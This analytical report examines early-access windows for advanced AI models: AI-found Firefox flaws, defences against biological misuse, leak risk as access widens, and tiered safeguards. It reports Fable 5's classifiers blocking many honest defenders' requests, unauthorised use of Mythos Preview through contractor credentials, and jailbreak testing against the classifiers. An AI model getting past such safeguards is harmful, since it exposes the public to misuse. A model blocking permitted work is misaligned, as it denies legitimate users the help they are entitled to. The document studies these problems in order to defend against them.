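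*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) is more favourable to patching than Rescorla was. It studies programmes that pay people to report flaws in Firefox and Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, and concludes that finding and fixing flaws clearly makes it harder for attackers to find any.

AI has probably made attackers and defenders much more likely to find the same flaws, because both now use the same or similar models. The near-simultaneous reports of the PHP2Shell flaw fit this, but nobody has measured how often it happens with AI models in general. A stronger model would presumably find most of the flaws a weaker one finds, plus some that it missed. If so, fixes made during an exclusive-access window protect well against attackers who later get the same model, but less well against those with a better one.

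Fast updates also make a fix more valuable, because they reduce C_pub. If a browser updates itself so quickly that public attacks do only a tenth as much damage as secret ones, publishing a fix is worthwhile at any overlap above about 9%. The 2017 overlap figures for Chrome and Firefox were both above that. The threshold is much higher for an industrial controller that nobody updates for a year.

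### What happened to the supply of flaws in Firefox

Mozilla has searched Firefox for security flaws with several generations of models. Version 148 fixed 22 flaws found with Claude Opus 4.6, and version 150 fixed 271 found with an early version of Mythos Preview. Even Bruce Schneier, a sceptic about Mythos Preview, called the 271 "an extraordinary number" in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026).

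Mozilla's technology chief, Bobby Holley, said the flaws are "finite" and defenders can "finally find them all", according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. Mozilla had seen no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found. This is encouraging, but it describes what one model found in one search, and a later model might find flaws that even the best people would miss.

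A better search method also contributed to the jump from 22 to 271. The 22 came from 112 reports that Anthropic sent over two weeks, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that its engineers then built their own system, which filters out false alarms by having a model write and run a test for each suspected bug. They used it with Opus 4.6 to find many more flaws before switching to Mythos Preview.

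Counting every security fix, whoever or whatever found the flaw, gives a fairer comparison over time:

| Period or release | Security flaws fixed | Approximate rate per day |
|---|---|---|
| Typical month in 2025 | 20–30 | 1 or fewer |
| February and March 2026 | 60–70 a month | 2 |
| April 2026 | 423 | 14 |
| Firefox 159, 27 October 2026 | 167 | 10 |

The figure for Firefox 159 comes from Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026). Mozilla has released new versions faster since September (Braun and Kerschbaumer, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, 2026), so the fall from 423 to 167 overstates the decline in the rate of fixes. Firefox went from version 153 in late July to version 159 in late October, or about 16 days per version. Dividing 167 by 16 gives the rate of ten a day, and counting any fixes in smaller updates between versions would raise it.

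The flaws have not become less serious either. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 Mythos Preview flaws (66%) as high severity, compared with 108 of 167 (65%) in Firefox 159. In November, after Mozilla had been searching the browser with AI for about nine months, OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 Cyber model had found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*, 2026).

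There is no clear sign yet that the supply of flaws is running out. The rate in October was somewhat lower than in April but still at least ten times that of 2025. Holley could still be right, because models were improving and developers were adding new code throughout. Mozilla could separate these effects with Ozment and Schechter's method, by dating each flaw and counting only those already in the browser in April. If successive models found fewer and fewer of these, the old code would be running out of flaws even if the totals stayed high.

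Removing only some of a program's flaws still has some value. Suppose an attacker's model could find 50 usable flaws and defenders remove 45 of them. The attacker can still get in, but if the model searches at random, finding a first flaw will take roughly nine times as long. This may deter a criminal with a small budget, though probably not a government.

### Design changes and isolation

Mozilla's logs contain unusually direct evidence of a defence that held against a stronger attacker. Firefox runs each website's code in a sandbox, a process with few privileges, so an attacker who takes over that process still has to escape it. In earlier years, human researchers escaped several times by altering prototypes, the templates from which JavaScript objects take their behaviour, in the browser's more privileged main process. Mozilla responded by making prototypes unchangeable by default instead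 of fixing each case separately. When it later used AI models to look for escapes, they tried this route many times and the change stopped them.

The sandbox works in a similar way on a larger scale. Even a serious flaw in Firefox is usually not enough on its own to take over a computer, because the attacker has to combine it with others to get through each layer. This remains true whichever model the attacker uses. But the barriers are software too, and the AI search found several ways through them. One used a gap in how RLBox, the system that confines third-party code inside Firefox, checks data leaving the confined area.

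Isolation is therefore durable only if defenders keep searching the barrier for flaws. This is much easier than searching everything behind it, and AI has made it easier still. Mozilla had relied heavily on fuzzing, which tests a program with automatically generated inputs, but fuzzing is poor at finding sandbox escapes. AI models cover this part of the browser far more thoroughly.

Adding isolation to an old program can take a lot of work, because engineers have to decide which parts may exchange data and then rewrite the connections between them. A team could probably confine one risky component, such as an image decoder, within an exclusive-access window, but splitting up a whole browser or operating system takes years.

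### Safer languages and automatic translation

Much of the world's basic software is written in C and C++, which let a program write outside its allotted memory or use memory it has already released. Many of the Firefox flaws that Mozilla disclosed in May involved the use of released memory. Languages such as Rust prevent nearly all errors of both kinds by refusing to compile code that could cause them. A stronger model can't exploit an error the compiler has ruled out, although it can still look for logic errors and mistakes in the small sections where programmers have switched the checks off.

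Google reported that memory errors made up 76% of Android's security flaws in 2019, 24% in 2024 and less than 20% in 2025. The number of these flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so the share didn't fall only because other flaws became more common. Google achieved this mainly by writing new code in safer languages and leaving most of the old code alone. This limited the cost to training and new tools, but the improvement took years.

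Writing only new code in Rust leaves existing flaws in place, so the approach relies on old code becoming safer as people gradually find them. The AI searches of 2026 make that a riskier assumption. They found flaws in Firefox that were 15 and 20 years old. In Ozment and Schechter's study of OpenBSD, 62% of the flaws were in code written before the study period, and that code still made up at least 61% of the final version.

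Translating old C code into Rust would remove these memory-safety bugs, and in 2024 the US defence research agency DARPA launched a programme to automate this. AI models can now write a first draft quickly, but it is slow to show that the new program behaves like the old one, including in odd cases that other software has come to depend on. A very literal translation can also keep much of the danger by switching off Rust's checks wherever the original code would fail them. The best candidates for translation within a window are small, well-tested components that handle data from untrusted sources, such as the code that opens images or fonts.

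### Formal proof

A formal proof gives a stronger guarantee than a safer language. Engineers write a precise specification of what a program should do, then prove mathematically that the code meets it for every possible input. If the specification rules out an attack and the assumptions about the hardware hold, no future model can find that attack in the proven code.

This has been far too expensive for most software. The standard example is seL4, a small operating system kernel whose developers completed the main proof in 2009. The proof covered roughly 8,700 lines of C and took about 20 person-years. At that rate, a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years.

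AI models have since become good at writing machine-checked proofs, which should greatly reduce this cost. A small, trusted program checks every step, so engineers don't have to trust the model that wrote the proof. But people still have to write the specification, or at least confirm that it describes what they want. A correct proof of the wrong specification leaves the program open to attack. Proof is most useful for small pieces of code that much else depends on, such as a cryptography library or the barrier around a sandbox.

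### Scanning code before release

In May, Mozilla planned to have models check each change to Firefox as programmers submitted it, in addition to searching existing files. A flaw caught then never exposes users and needs no public report or emergency update. The delay between finding a flaw and protecting users, which is part of the earlier calculation of how much work fits into a window, almost disappears.

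Scanning mainly requires extra computing and engineers' time to deal with false alarms. It is also the only practice here that directly reduces how many new flaws enter code in languages like C without requiring programmers to switch languages. But it catches only the flaws the current model can detect. When a stronger model arrives, developers have to rescan everything they have already released, and for a while attackers with that model can search the same code.

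### Which activities last longest?

A faster update system protects against flaws that nobody has found yet, because it shortens the time each one stays open. Mozilla keeps the details of fixed bugs private until most users have updated, so a faster system also lets it hide those details for most of the time users are at risk. Attackers can still study the changed code, and the benefit will shrink as attacks get faster.

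Skills last too, provided that staff stay and can get access to new models. Mozilla needed many rounds of adjustment to build a system that finds bugs, removes duplicates, ranks them and follows each one to a released fix. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort. Mozilla describes switching to a new model as trivial once the system is in place. An organisation that builds such a system in one window can start a full search on the first day of the next.

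The following ranking puts the most durable activities first. The times are rough estimates for a competent team.

| Activity | Protection against a stronger model | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting a system or removing an unused feature | Complete for that route of attack | Days to weeks |
| Ruling out a class of flaw by design, language or proof | Nearly complete for that class | Months for one component, years for a large program |
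| Isolating components | Strong, if defenders keep searching the barrier | Months to years |
| Speeding up updates | Partial, but covers flaws of every kind | Weeks to months |
| Building search systems and skills | Depends on access to the new model | Months |
| Fixing individual flaws | Good for those flaws, uncertain for the program | Days to months per flaw |
| Scanning once without fixing anything | None | Days |

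A task can rank low and still be urgent. A website owner who heard of PHP2Shell on 21 October needed the patch that day, and a plan to rewrite PHP in a safer language would not have helped. But an organisation that spends every window only on urgent patches will face much the same work when the next model arrives.

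## What can be prepared against biological misuse in the same months?

A software company can find a flaw, fix it and send the fix to millions of machines within weeks. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, argue that this made Claude Mythos Preview fairly easy to deal with, and that a few weeks' lead "might have been all that defenders needed" at companies such as Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks. That estimate is too optimistic for volunteer-run software, where most reported flaws were still unfixed after seven months. Even so, vaccines, stockpiles and sturdier infrastructure take much longer to prepare than software fixes, because physical protection can't be sent out remotely and factories need time to produce supplies such as masks.

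Defenders against biological attacks also know less about what they are defending against. A flaw in Firefox exists before anyone attacks it, so Mozilla can find and fix it first. A health agency usually can't make a vaccine against an engineered virus before the virus appears. But it can prepare measures that work against many pathogens, such as masks and clean air, and it can get ready to respond faster to an outbreak.

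OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) acknowledges that "Biology is physical" and that progress depends on laboratories, manufacturing and public trust. It covers much the same measures as Toner's sketch but gives no costs or lead times.

### How capable are the models?

The leading developers switched on their strongest biological safeguards in 2025, before they had proof that their models were dangerous. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, because it could not rule out that the model would give meaningful help with biological weapons, according to its *System card* (2025). OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as "High" capability in biology. It gave GPT-5 the same rating in August, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

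The assessments of 2026 are more worrying. Under Anthropic's thresholds, a model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and CB-2 if it could stand in for the rare experts needed to create a new one. In September Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It had been less sure about Mythos 5 in June, finding the CB-2 judgement much less clear than for earlier models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the High rating to all three models in that family, including the cheapest.

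These are companies' judgements of their own products. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* finds, from the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, that Anthropic relies heavily on labor-intensive tests. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May. Labor-intensive tests are slow, which is a problem when a new model appears every two or three months.

SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit, tested early versions of GPT-5.5 in April with OpenAI's biological filters off. The model outscored every human expert on written tests of biological knowledge. Its results on longer practical computer tasks were strong but less conclusive.

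### Is laboratory skill still the main barrier?

Many biologists think attackers lack practical skill more than information. Laboratory work depends on habits that people learn by failing repeatedly under supervision, and written instructions leave out many of them. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists in the 1990s, yet its attempts at biological attacks failed.

The best direct evidence comes from a randomised trial that the research group Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. In it, 153 novices attempted a series of harmless laboratory tasks that resembled steps in work with viruses. Some could use AI models and the internet, while the others could use only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core series, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual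 tasks, but the trial was too small to rule out either no benefit or a substantial one.

In Anthropic's 2025 trial with Claude Opus 4, by contrast, participants only had to write a plan, and those with the model scored about two and a half times as high as those without it. Good plans evidently don't turn novices into competent laboratory workers, at least with the models of mid-2025.

The skill argument is weaker for people who already have training. ARI's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025* (2026), an advocacy group's brief arguing for a law, estimates that roughly 100,000 people can engineer pandemic viruses. The figure is very uncertain, but thousands of scientists clearly have relevant skills. They would want help with the few steps outside their own field, and a trial with novices can't measure how much help these scientists would get. Anthropic's *Improving Fable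 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and can give operational support on others.

If skill is the barrier, defenders have more time than the delay before attackers get a capable model suggests. Suppose attackers get a capable open-weight model six months after defenders do, and then need a year of practice. Defenders would have 18 months to prepare, but only six against a state weapons programme or a trained scientist with a laboratory, who already have the skill.

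### Has a window already closed?

AISI has measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking, but nobody has published a comparable measurement for biology. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts closed models' lead at around four months but doesn't explain how it got the figure. The figure matches Epoch AI's estimate for general ability, which, as *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026) points out, rests on a generous definition of catching up.

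CAISI rated the open-weight GLM-5.2 level overall with GPT-5.2, which still allows a rough check. GPT-5.2 came out five months after ChatGPT agent, the first model for which OpenAI switched on its High safeguards. If skill in biology rises with general ability, anyone can now download a model at least as capable in biology as one that OpenAI thought too risky to release without those safeguards. That inference could be wrong, because a developer can remove dangerous biology from a model's training data and leave its other skills intact.

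Safeguards on open-weight models offer little reassurance. SecureBio tested 52 models on 542 questions written by 15 specialists. The most cautious closed models refused nearly all the dangerous questions, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. Users can also modify open-weight models to remove those refusals.

Defenders should therefore plan as though attackers already have the kind of help that worried developers in 2025, but the exclusive-access window may still be open for models that can replace rare experts.

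### Screening DNA orders

Researchers can design a DNA sequence on a computer and order it from a company that makes and ships it. Companies can screen these orders by using software to compare them with known dangerous sequences and having staff check that the customer is a genuine laboratory with a reason to want the DNA. Screening works whichever AI model helped the customer, and it restricts access to a physical product that even a skilled attacker may need.

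Screening DNA orders is also the cheapest of the main measures. The non-profit groups SecureDNA and IBBIS offer free screening software, so a company mainly pays for the staff who look into suspicious orders. A willing company could probably start within weeks.

Most large sellers of synthetic DNA screen orders voluntarily. The difficulty is sellers that are unwilling to screen, because US law does not require it, as ARI noted in January 2026. In 2024, the White House told researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen. An executive order in May 2025 called for a new version of that policy within 90 days, but the government missed the deadline.

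Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill in January 2026 that would make the Commerce Department write binding rules. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, endorsed it as a way to strengthen checks on sequences and customers. As of April, AIP's tracking page, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, listed no action on the bill after its introduction. Even if Congress passed it now, the department would have to draft rules, take comments and give companies time to comply, which usually takes a year or more.

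Early access to AI helps more with screening than with most other measures. In October 2025 Microsoft researchers and their partners reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that screening software missed some of them. Before publishing, they had told the software's makers privately, as security researchers do with software flaws, and helped them write an update that caught nearly all the designs most likely to work. The repair took about ten months, even though it needed no factory or clinical trial. A group that gets a new model early can look for such gaps before attackers do. Fourth Eon Biosecurity, one of OpenAI's partners, is testing a biology model that screens sequences by what they do, which should help with designs that resemble nothing on a list of known threats. The company has not yet published results.

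### Masks and cleaner air

Respirators, close-fitting masks that filter the air, protect against nearly every airborne disease, including ones nobody has identified. They have to be stockpiled before an outbreak. In March 2020 the US health department said the country had about 1% of the 3.5 billion masks it would need in a severe pandemic. The department planned to buy 500 million N95 respirators, the standard disposable type, over 18 months.

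At a dollar each, 500 million N95s would cost $500 million, but 50 million essential workers using one each working day would run out in two weeks. A reusable rubber respirator with replaceable filters costs perhaps $30, compared with about $130 for one worker's disposable masks over six months. Reusable respirators are therefore the better stockpile for a long outbreak, though they are less comfortable and make speech harder to understand. Equipping all 50 million workers with them would cost about $1.5 billion, and AI models cannot speed up the delivery of rubber or filter material.

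Cleaner indoor air protects people who never put on a mask. In the Wells–Riley model, a standard way to estimate airborne infection, the chance that a person in a room catches the disease is

1 − e^(−d)

where d is the dose, which falls in proportion to the supply of clean air. If a long meeting carries a 20% risk, d is about 0.22. Tripling the clean air cuts d to 0.074 and the risk to about 7%. The model assumes that the air mixes evenly, so it overstates the benefit for two people talking face to face.

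How soon indoor air can be made safer depends on the method. Anyone can build a useful air cleaner from a household fan and four or five filters in less than an hour, for around $100. Rebuilding ventilation takes years, and the US Government Accountability Office estimated in 2020 that about 36,000 schools needed to update or replace their heating and air systems. Installing ultraviolet lamps that kill airborne germs is faster than rebuilding ventilation but slower than building a fan filter, because there are few installers and buildings differ. ASHRAE, the professional body for ventilation engineers, published a standard for controlling airborne infection in 2023, but building owners can ignore it unless their local building code includes it. An AI model could help engineers plan the work, but it would do little to speed up purchasing and construction.

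### Detecting an outbreak earlier

An outbreak that doubles every four days grows 128-fold in four weeks, so health agencies have a much better chance of containing it if they are warned a month earlier. Ordinary tests find only the virus they target, but metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as wastewater from an airport, and can reveal a virus that nobody was looking for.

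A small disease surveillance system can be set up within an exclusive-access window. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention began testing volunteers at a few airports in autumn 2021, and within months found one variant of the Covid-19 virus about six weeks before anyone else in the country reported it. The programme has cost tens of millions of dollars, far less than a pandemic would. But it was tracking variants of one known virus. A national network for detecting unknown viruses would probably take years to build, because it needs more sequencing, laboratories that can confirm an alarm, and officials with the authority to act on it.

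OpenAI wants AI to search for anomalies in sequencing data and combine them with reports from clinics and farms. This could save analysts days on each alarm once samples are coming in. It remains harder to judge how dangerous a new virus is. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that specialised biological models still struggle to predict the effects of viral mutations, especially in cases unlike their training data.

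### A vaccine in 100 days

Design took up little of the time needed to develop the Covid-19 vaccines. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020. Moderna and US government scientists had settled on a vaccine design two days later, so a model that designed it instantly would have saved only two days. The first volunteer got a dose on 16 March, large trials began in July, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, on 2 December. That was 326 days after the genome was published, which was extraordinarily fast for a vaccine.

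The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international fund for vaccine development, wants to cut the total to 100 days. Modellers at Imperial College London estimated that vaccines on that schedule would have prevented about eight million Covid-19 deaths. The target depends on work done years earlier. Scientists would develop and test a prototype vaccine for each dangerous family of viruses, so that they would only have to adapt it when a new virus from that family appeared. Trial sites would have their protocols ready, regulators would already know the technology, and factories would keep capacity free. CEPI sought $3.5 billion for its 2022–2026 programme, while Operation Warp Speed spent more than $10 billion during a single emergency.

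The US has instead cut support for mRNA, one of the fastest vaccine technologies. In August 2025 its health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million.

AI is speeding up the design of drugs and vaccines. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) describes an internal model that sped up more than 30 open-source programs for predicting and designing molecules by a factor of about four on average, in just under four weeks. Better designs could save time later, because developers have to start again when a candidate fails in a trial. But volunteers still need weeks to develop immunity, and a trial has to wait until enough of them have been exposed to the disease. For now, AI shortens drug and vaccine work most where there is no good candidate yet, as with many antiviral drugs.

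### Which defenders can use the models?

Safeguards against attackers also block many defenders. Fable 5 at first blocked almost all biology questions and diverted them to a weaker model. An update in August reduced these diversions by about 85%, but Fable 5 still sent the weaker model questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, which vaccine researchers need to ask.

Both companies now make exceptions for vetted users. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced sponsored access to GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model, for people building defensive tools. Partners include CEPI, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. OpenAI has a separate route for its general models. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks organisations to describe themselves and their intended uses, and OpenAI's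 *Life Science Research Special Access Program* also considers biosafety and security controls.

Anthropic was slower to open its strongest models to biologists. By September it had developed an access programme with the US government but had not opened enrolment. In November, seven months after Project Glasswing began, biomedical organisations could apply for access to the new Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

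The delay may have set defenders back less than it seems. In a protein design test reported in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the new model scored 85%, and the less capable Opus 5.5 scored 83% with its safeguards off. On similar work, defenders with permission to use the earlier model this way lose little by waiting for the new one.

### What fits into six months

If a measure takes L months and the window lasts six, work has to start L − 6 months before the window opens. The times below are rough, and those for laws, networks and buildings are guesses based on similar projects.

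| Measure | Time needed | Latest start | Does a new AI model speed it up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening by a willing DNA company | Weeks to months | During the window | Yes, for unfamiliar designs |
| Legal duty to screen | 1–2 years after a law passes | 6–18 months before | Hardly |
| 500 million disposable respirators | 18 months | 12 months before | No |
| Portable air cleaners | Days to months | During the window | No |
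| New ventilation in public buildings | Years | Years before | Slightly, in planning |
| Sequencing at a few airports | Months | During the window | Yes, in analysis |
| National sequencing network | Years | Years before | Yes, in analysis |
| Prototype vaccines, trial sites and spare factories | Years | Years before | Partly, in design |

An agency that starts on the first day of a window can expect better screening at cooperative companies, some air cleaners, a few sequencing sites and about a third of its respirator order. The 100-day vaccine doesn't fit in this table as a single task, because the 100 days start when scientists identify the new pathogen. Whether 100 days is achievable depends on the work in the last row.

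A government with a limited budget should pay for masks, clean air and screening first. Screening might prevent an outbreak, and masks and clean air have to slow the disease until a vaccine arrives. The government also has little reason to wait for a more alarming model. Toner thought the window for novice-level help was already open in spring 2025, and an 18-month order for respirators placed then would have been complete by autumn 2026.

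## How can early access be widened without handing the capability to attackers?

For the first eight weeks, only about 50 organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic then added 150 more, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). At the time, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Defenders without access have to rely on weaker tools, but admitting more of them could give attackers more ways to get in.

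Each new member of an early-access program usually helps less than the one before, because a sensible developer starts with the companies whose software the most people depend on. Fixing a flaw at Microsoft protects hundreds of millions of people, while the ten-thousandth member may protect little beyond its own network. The risk each member adds doesn't shrink in the same way, because a small company's password opens the same model as Microsoft's and is probably easier to steal.

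### How the risk of a leak adds up

Suppose each organisation has a chance p of leaking access during a window, and that leaks are independent. The chance of at least one leak among n organisations is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 0.2%, the chance is about 10% for 50 organisations, 33% for 200 and 86% for 1,000. The 0.2% is an assumption, since nobody has measured p.

Adding a member is worthwhile if its work is expected to prevent more damage than the extra risk of a leak is expected to cause. If a member raises the chance of a leak by 0.2 percentage points, it has to prevent at least about one five-hundredth of the damage a leak would do. Apple would easily pass this test, but a company that protects only itself might not.

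A developer that expects to admit an organisation eventually should do so early, because joining late reduces the benefit of access more than it reduces the risk of a leak. The 150 organisations that joined on 2 June were exposed for 90 of the window's 146 days, which lowers the programme's total risk from 33% to about 25%. But an organisation searching its own code needed about 57 days to fix a flaw and install the patch, so a June member had 33 useful days of searching, compared with 89 for a member that started in April. The June member therefore carried 62% of the April member's risk but got only 37% of the benefit.

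The answer changes if a few members carry most of the risk. Suppose 190 of the 200 each have a 0.05% chance of a leak, and ten careless ones each have a 3% chance. The average is still about 0.2% and the total risk is still 33%, but excluding the ten cuts the total to 9%. That is slightly less than the risk from 50 average members, so checking applicants' security can matter more than limiting their number. Anthropic required its June partners to meet security requirements before they got access. But many of the organisations that would fail such a check are the hospitals and utilities that most need help.

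A shared supplier adds a risk that cutting membership doesn't reduce. If everyone's access also depends on one contractor with a 5% chance of a leak, the total risk is 36% with 200 average members, 14% with 50, and still 7% with ten, most of it from the contractor.

### The unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

On 21 April Bloomberg reported that a few people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the group got in with the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that did evaluation work for Anthropic. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds that they guessed the model's location from details of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that helps to train AI models.

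The group almost certainly did have access, because Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration. Bloomberg's source said the group had used the model regularly, but not for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments" (Jungco, 2026, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*). The company had found no sign that the activity went beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. During the investigation, VKTR noted that Anthropic had not confirmed exactly how the group got in, whether it had cut them off, or whether they had used the model's hacking capabilities.

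David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen". He thought thousands of people across the partner companies probably had access, and that each additional person made a leak more likely. He also inferred from the incident that China already had the model, but gave no evidence.

Lindner's arithmetic is right, but the incident is poor evidence against a large programme. The group reportedly got in through one of Anthropic's own contractors, which could have happened even with only five partners in Project Glasswing. If 50 members create a 10% risk spread evenly over 146 days, the chance of a leak on the first day is less than one in a thousand, so the timing also suggests that the contractor was a much greater risk than the 0.2% assumption allows.

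### Closing an account and losing the weights

The group at the vendor had access to the model through an account, which a developer can close. As far as anyone has reported, they did not copy the model's weights. If they had, closing the account would not have stopped them from using the model.

Closing a misused account does not undo all the harm. An attacker keeps any exploits the model has written, and a rival developer keeps any answers it has collected for distillation. But the attacker has to start again when a new target or patch appears, and the model's developer may have a record of what the model was asked to do. Since June, Anthropic has kept such records for 30 days by default for all Mythos-class models, partly to detect attacks spread over many harmless-looking requests.

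Project Glasswing's partners used the model through Anthropic's own service or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so they did not need the weights. Admitting another partner, such as a hospital, therefore raises the risk that someone will misuse an account but hardly changes the risk that the weights will be stolen. That second risk depends on the security of Anthropic and of the data centres that run the model.

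Rosen and Covino warn in *After Mythos*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, that most leading AI companies remain vulnerable to highly capable states and criminals. They recommend technical standards for high-security data centres and a small trial to find out what it would cost to run models under much stricter protection. They also want the US National Security Agency to help developers and data centres detect threats, on a voluntary basis.

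Under the admission test from the leak calculation, a developer that can detect and stop misuse within days can admit thousands of account holders, because a leaked account does limited damage. But hardly any outside organisation could do enough good with a copy of the weights to justify the risk of that copy leaking.

### From a finished patch to direct access

A developer can also reduce the damage from a leaked account by limiting what the account can do. The table below lists forms of access from narrowest to widest.

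| Form of access | Examples | What an attacker gets from a stolen account |
|---|---|---|
| Products that return only a patch, a list of flaws or an alert | Claude Security | Flaws in any code the account can scan |
| A model behind misuse filters | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 | Little help with hacking unless the filters fail |
| Reduced filters for vetted users | GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | Help with finding flaws and writing test exploits |
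| Direct access with few filters | Claude Mythos 5, GPT-5.5-Cyber | Nearly all of the model's hacking ability |

Products that return only results suit organisations with weak security, because users cannot ask for an attack. Claude Security gives each flaw a category, a severity rating and a suggested fix, and a person has to approve every patch. Anthropic intends it for code the customer owns. Open-source code is free to copy, though, so an attacker who could pass it off as their own would get a list of flaws in software that other people use.

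Building the model into security companies' products also moves risk to those companies. They, rather than their customers, hold the accounts that can instruct the model, so someone who broke into a company's systems might get direct access. This makes the companies shared suppliers, like the contractor in the leak calculation. Anthropic says it and its partners have measures to keep the model within its intended task.

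OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the other three levels differ, using a known flaw in the web software React. When a user asks ordinary GPT-5.5 for a working exploit, it refuses or offers a safer alternative, such as a tool that checks whether a system runs the affected version. With Trusted Access, the model writes the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on. If the user then asks it to run the exploit against a live website, it offers only to help check systems the user owns, whereas GPT-5.5-Cyber carries out the test.

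The models at all three levels have about the same underlying ability. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive, and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every cyber test. OpenAI recommends the middle level for most security work, including reviewing code, analysing malware and checking that patches work. Trusted Access still blocks requests to steal passwords, hide from detection or attack other people's systems. From 1 June, individuals using the most permissive models had to use phishing-resistant logins, and organisations could confirm that they already had them.

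Vetting can establish who an applicant is and where they work, but not what they will do later or whether they will share a password. The person whose credentials let the forum group in had a legitimate job with a contractor. Vetting therefore works best alongside monitoring for unusual use of approved accounts.

### The safeguards that allowed Fable 5's release

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, nine weeks after Project Glasswing began. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with stronger safeguards. The most important safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse in requests and answers. When they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. According to Anthropic, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

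A week before the release, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards strong enough for such a model. It had also described making safeguards both strong and precise as a major challenge. Fable 5's safeguards were strong but blocked far more than necessary, which let Anthropic release the model without first solving the harder problem of telling defenders from attackers. Anthropic had also doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards in the month before the release.

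Several groups tested the safeguards against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's protections. An outside bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of harmful tasks, in more than 1,000 hours of testing. AISI made progress towards one in a short initial test. Another outside tester sent Fable 5 single harmful requests, and the model complied with none of them, even when the tester used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. But an attacker with time and money can try new techniques over many requests, and Anthropic thinks complete protection is probably impossible. It aims to make jailbreaks so slow and expensive that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely.

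Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless. With this "safety margin", a small jailbreak may unlock only a harmless task near the boundary. But most of the people it blocks are honest. Suppose one security request in 1,000 comes from an attacker, and a filter blocks 99% of attackers' requests and 5% of honest ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it would block 99 from attackers and nearly 5,000 from honest users.

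As a result, defenders initially could not use Fable 5 to search for flaws, although it was one of the best models for the job. In September Anthropic released Fable 5.1, which can search for flaws but still passes requests for exploits, simulated attacks and scans of compiled programs to weaker models. Users of Anthropic's coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interruptions from the cyber safeguards. Blocking exploit requests still hinders defenders, because a working exploit is the best proof that a flaw is real. Volunteers without special access can now find more suspected flaws but have a harder time weeding out false alarms before reporting what they find.

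The 30-day record of requests was another obstacle, because some companies must keep their data away from outside suppliers. Anthropic responded with a system that stores the records in the customer's own cloud and, by default, leaves any human review to the customer. More than 100 customers helped develop it. Anthropic planned to introduce it in stages from the autumn and let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 without the 30-day record in the meantime.

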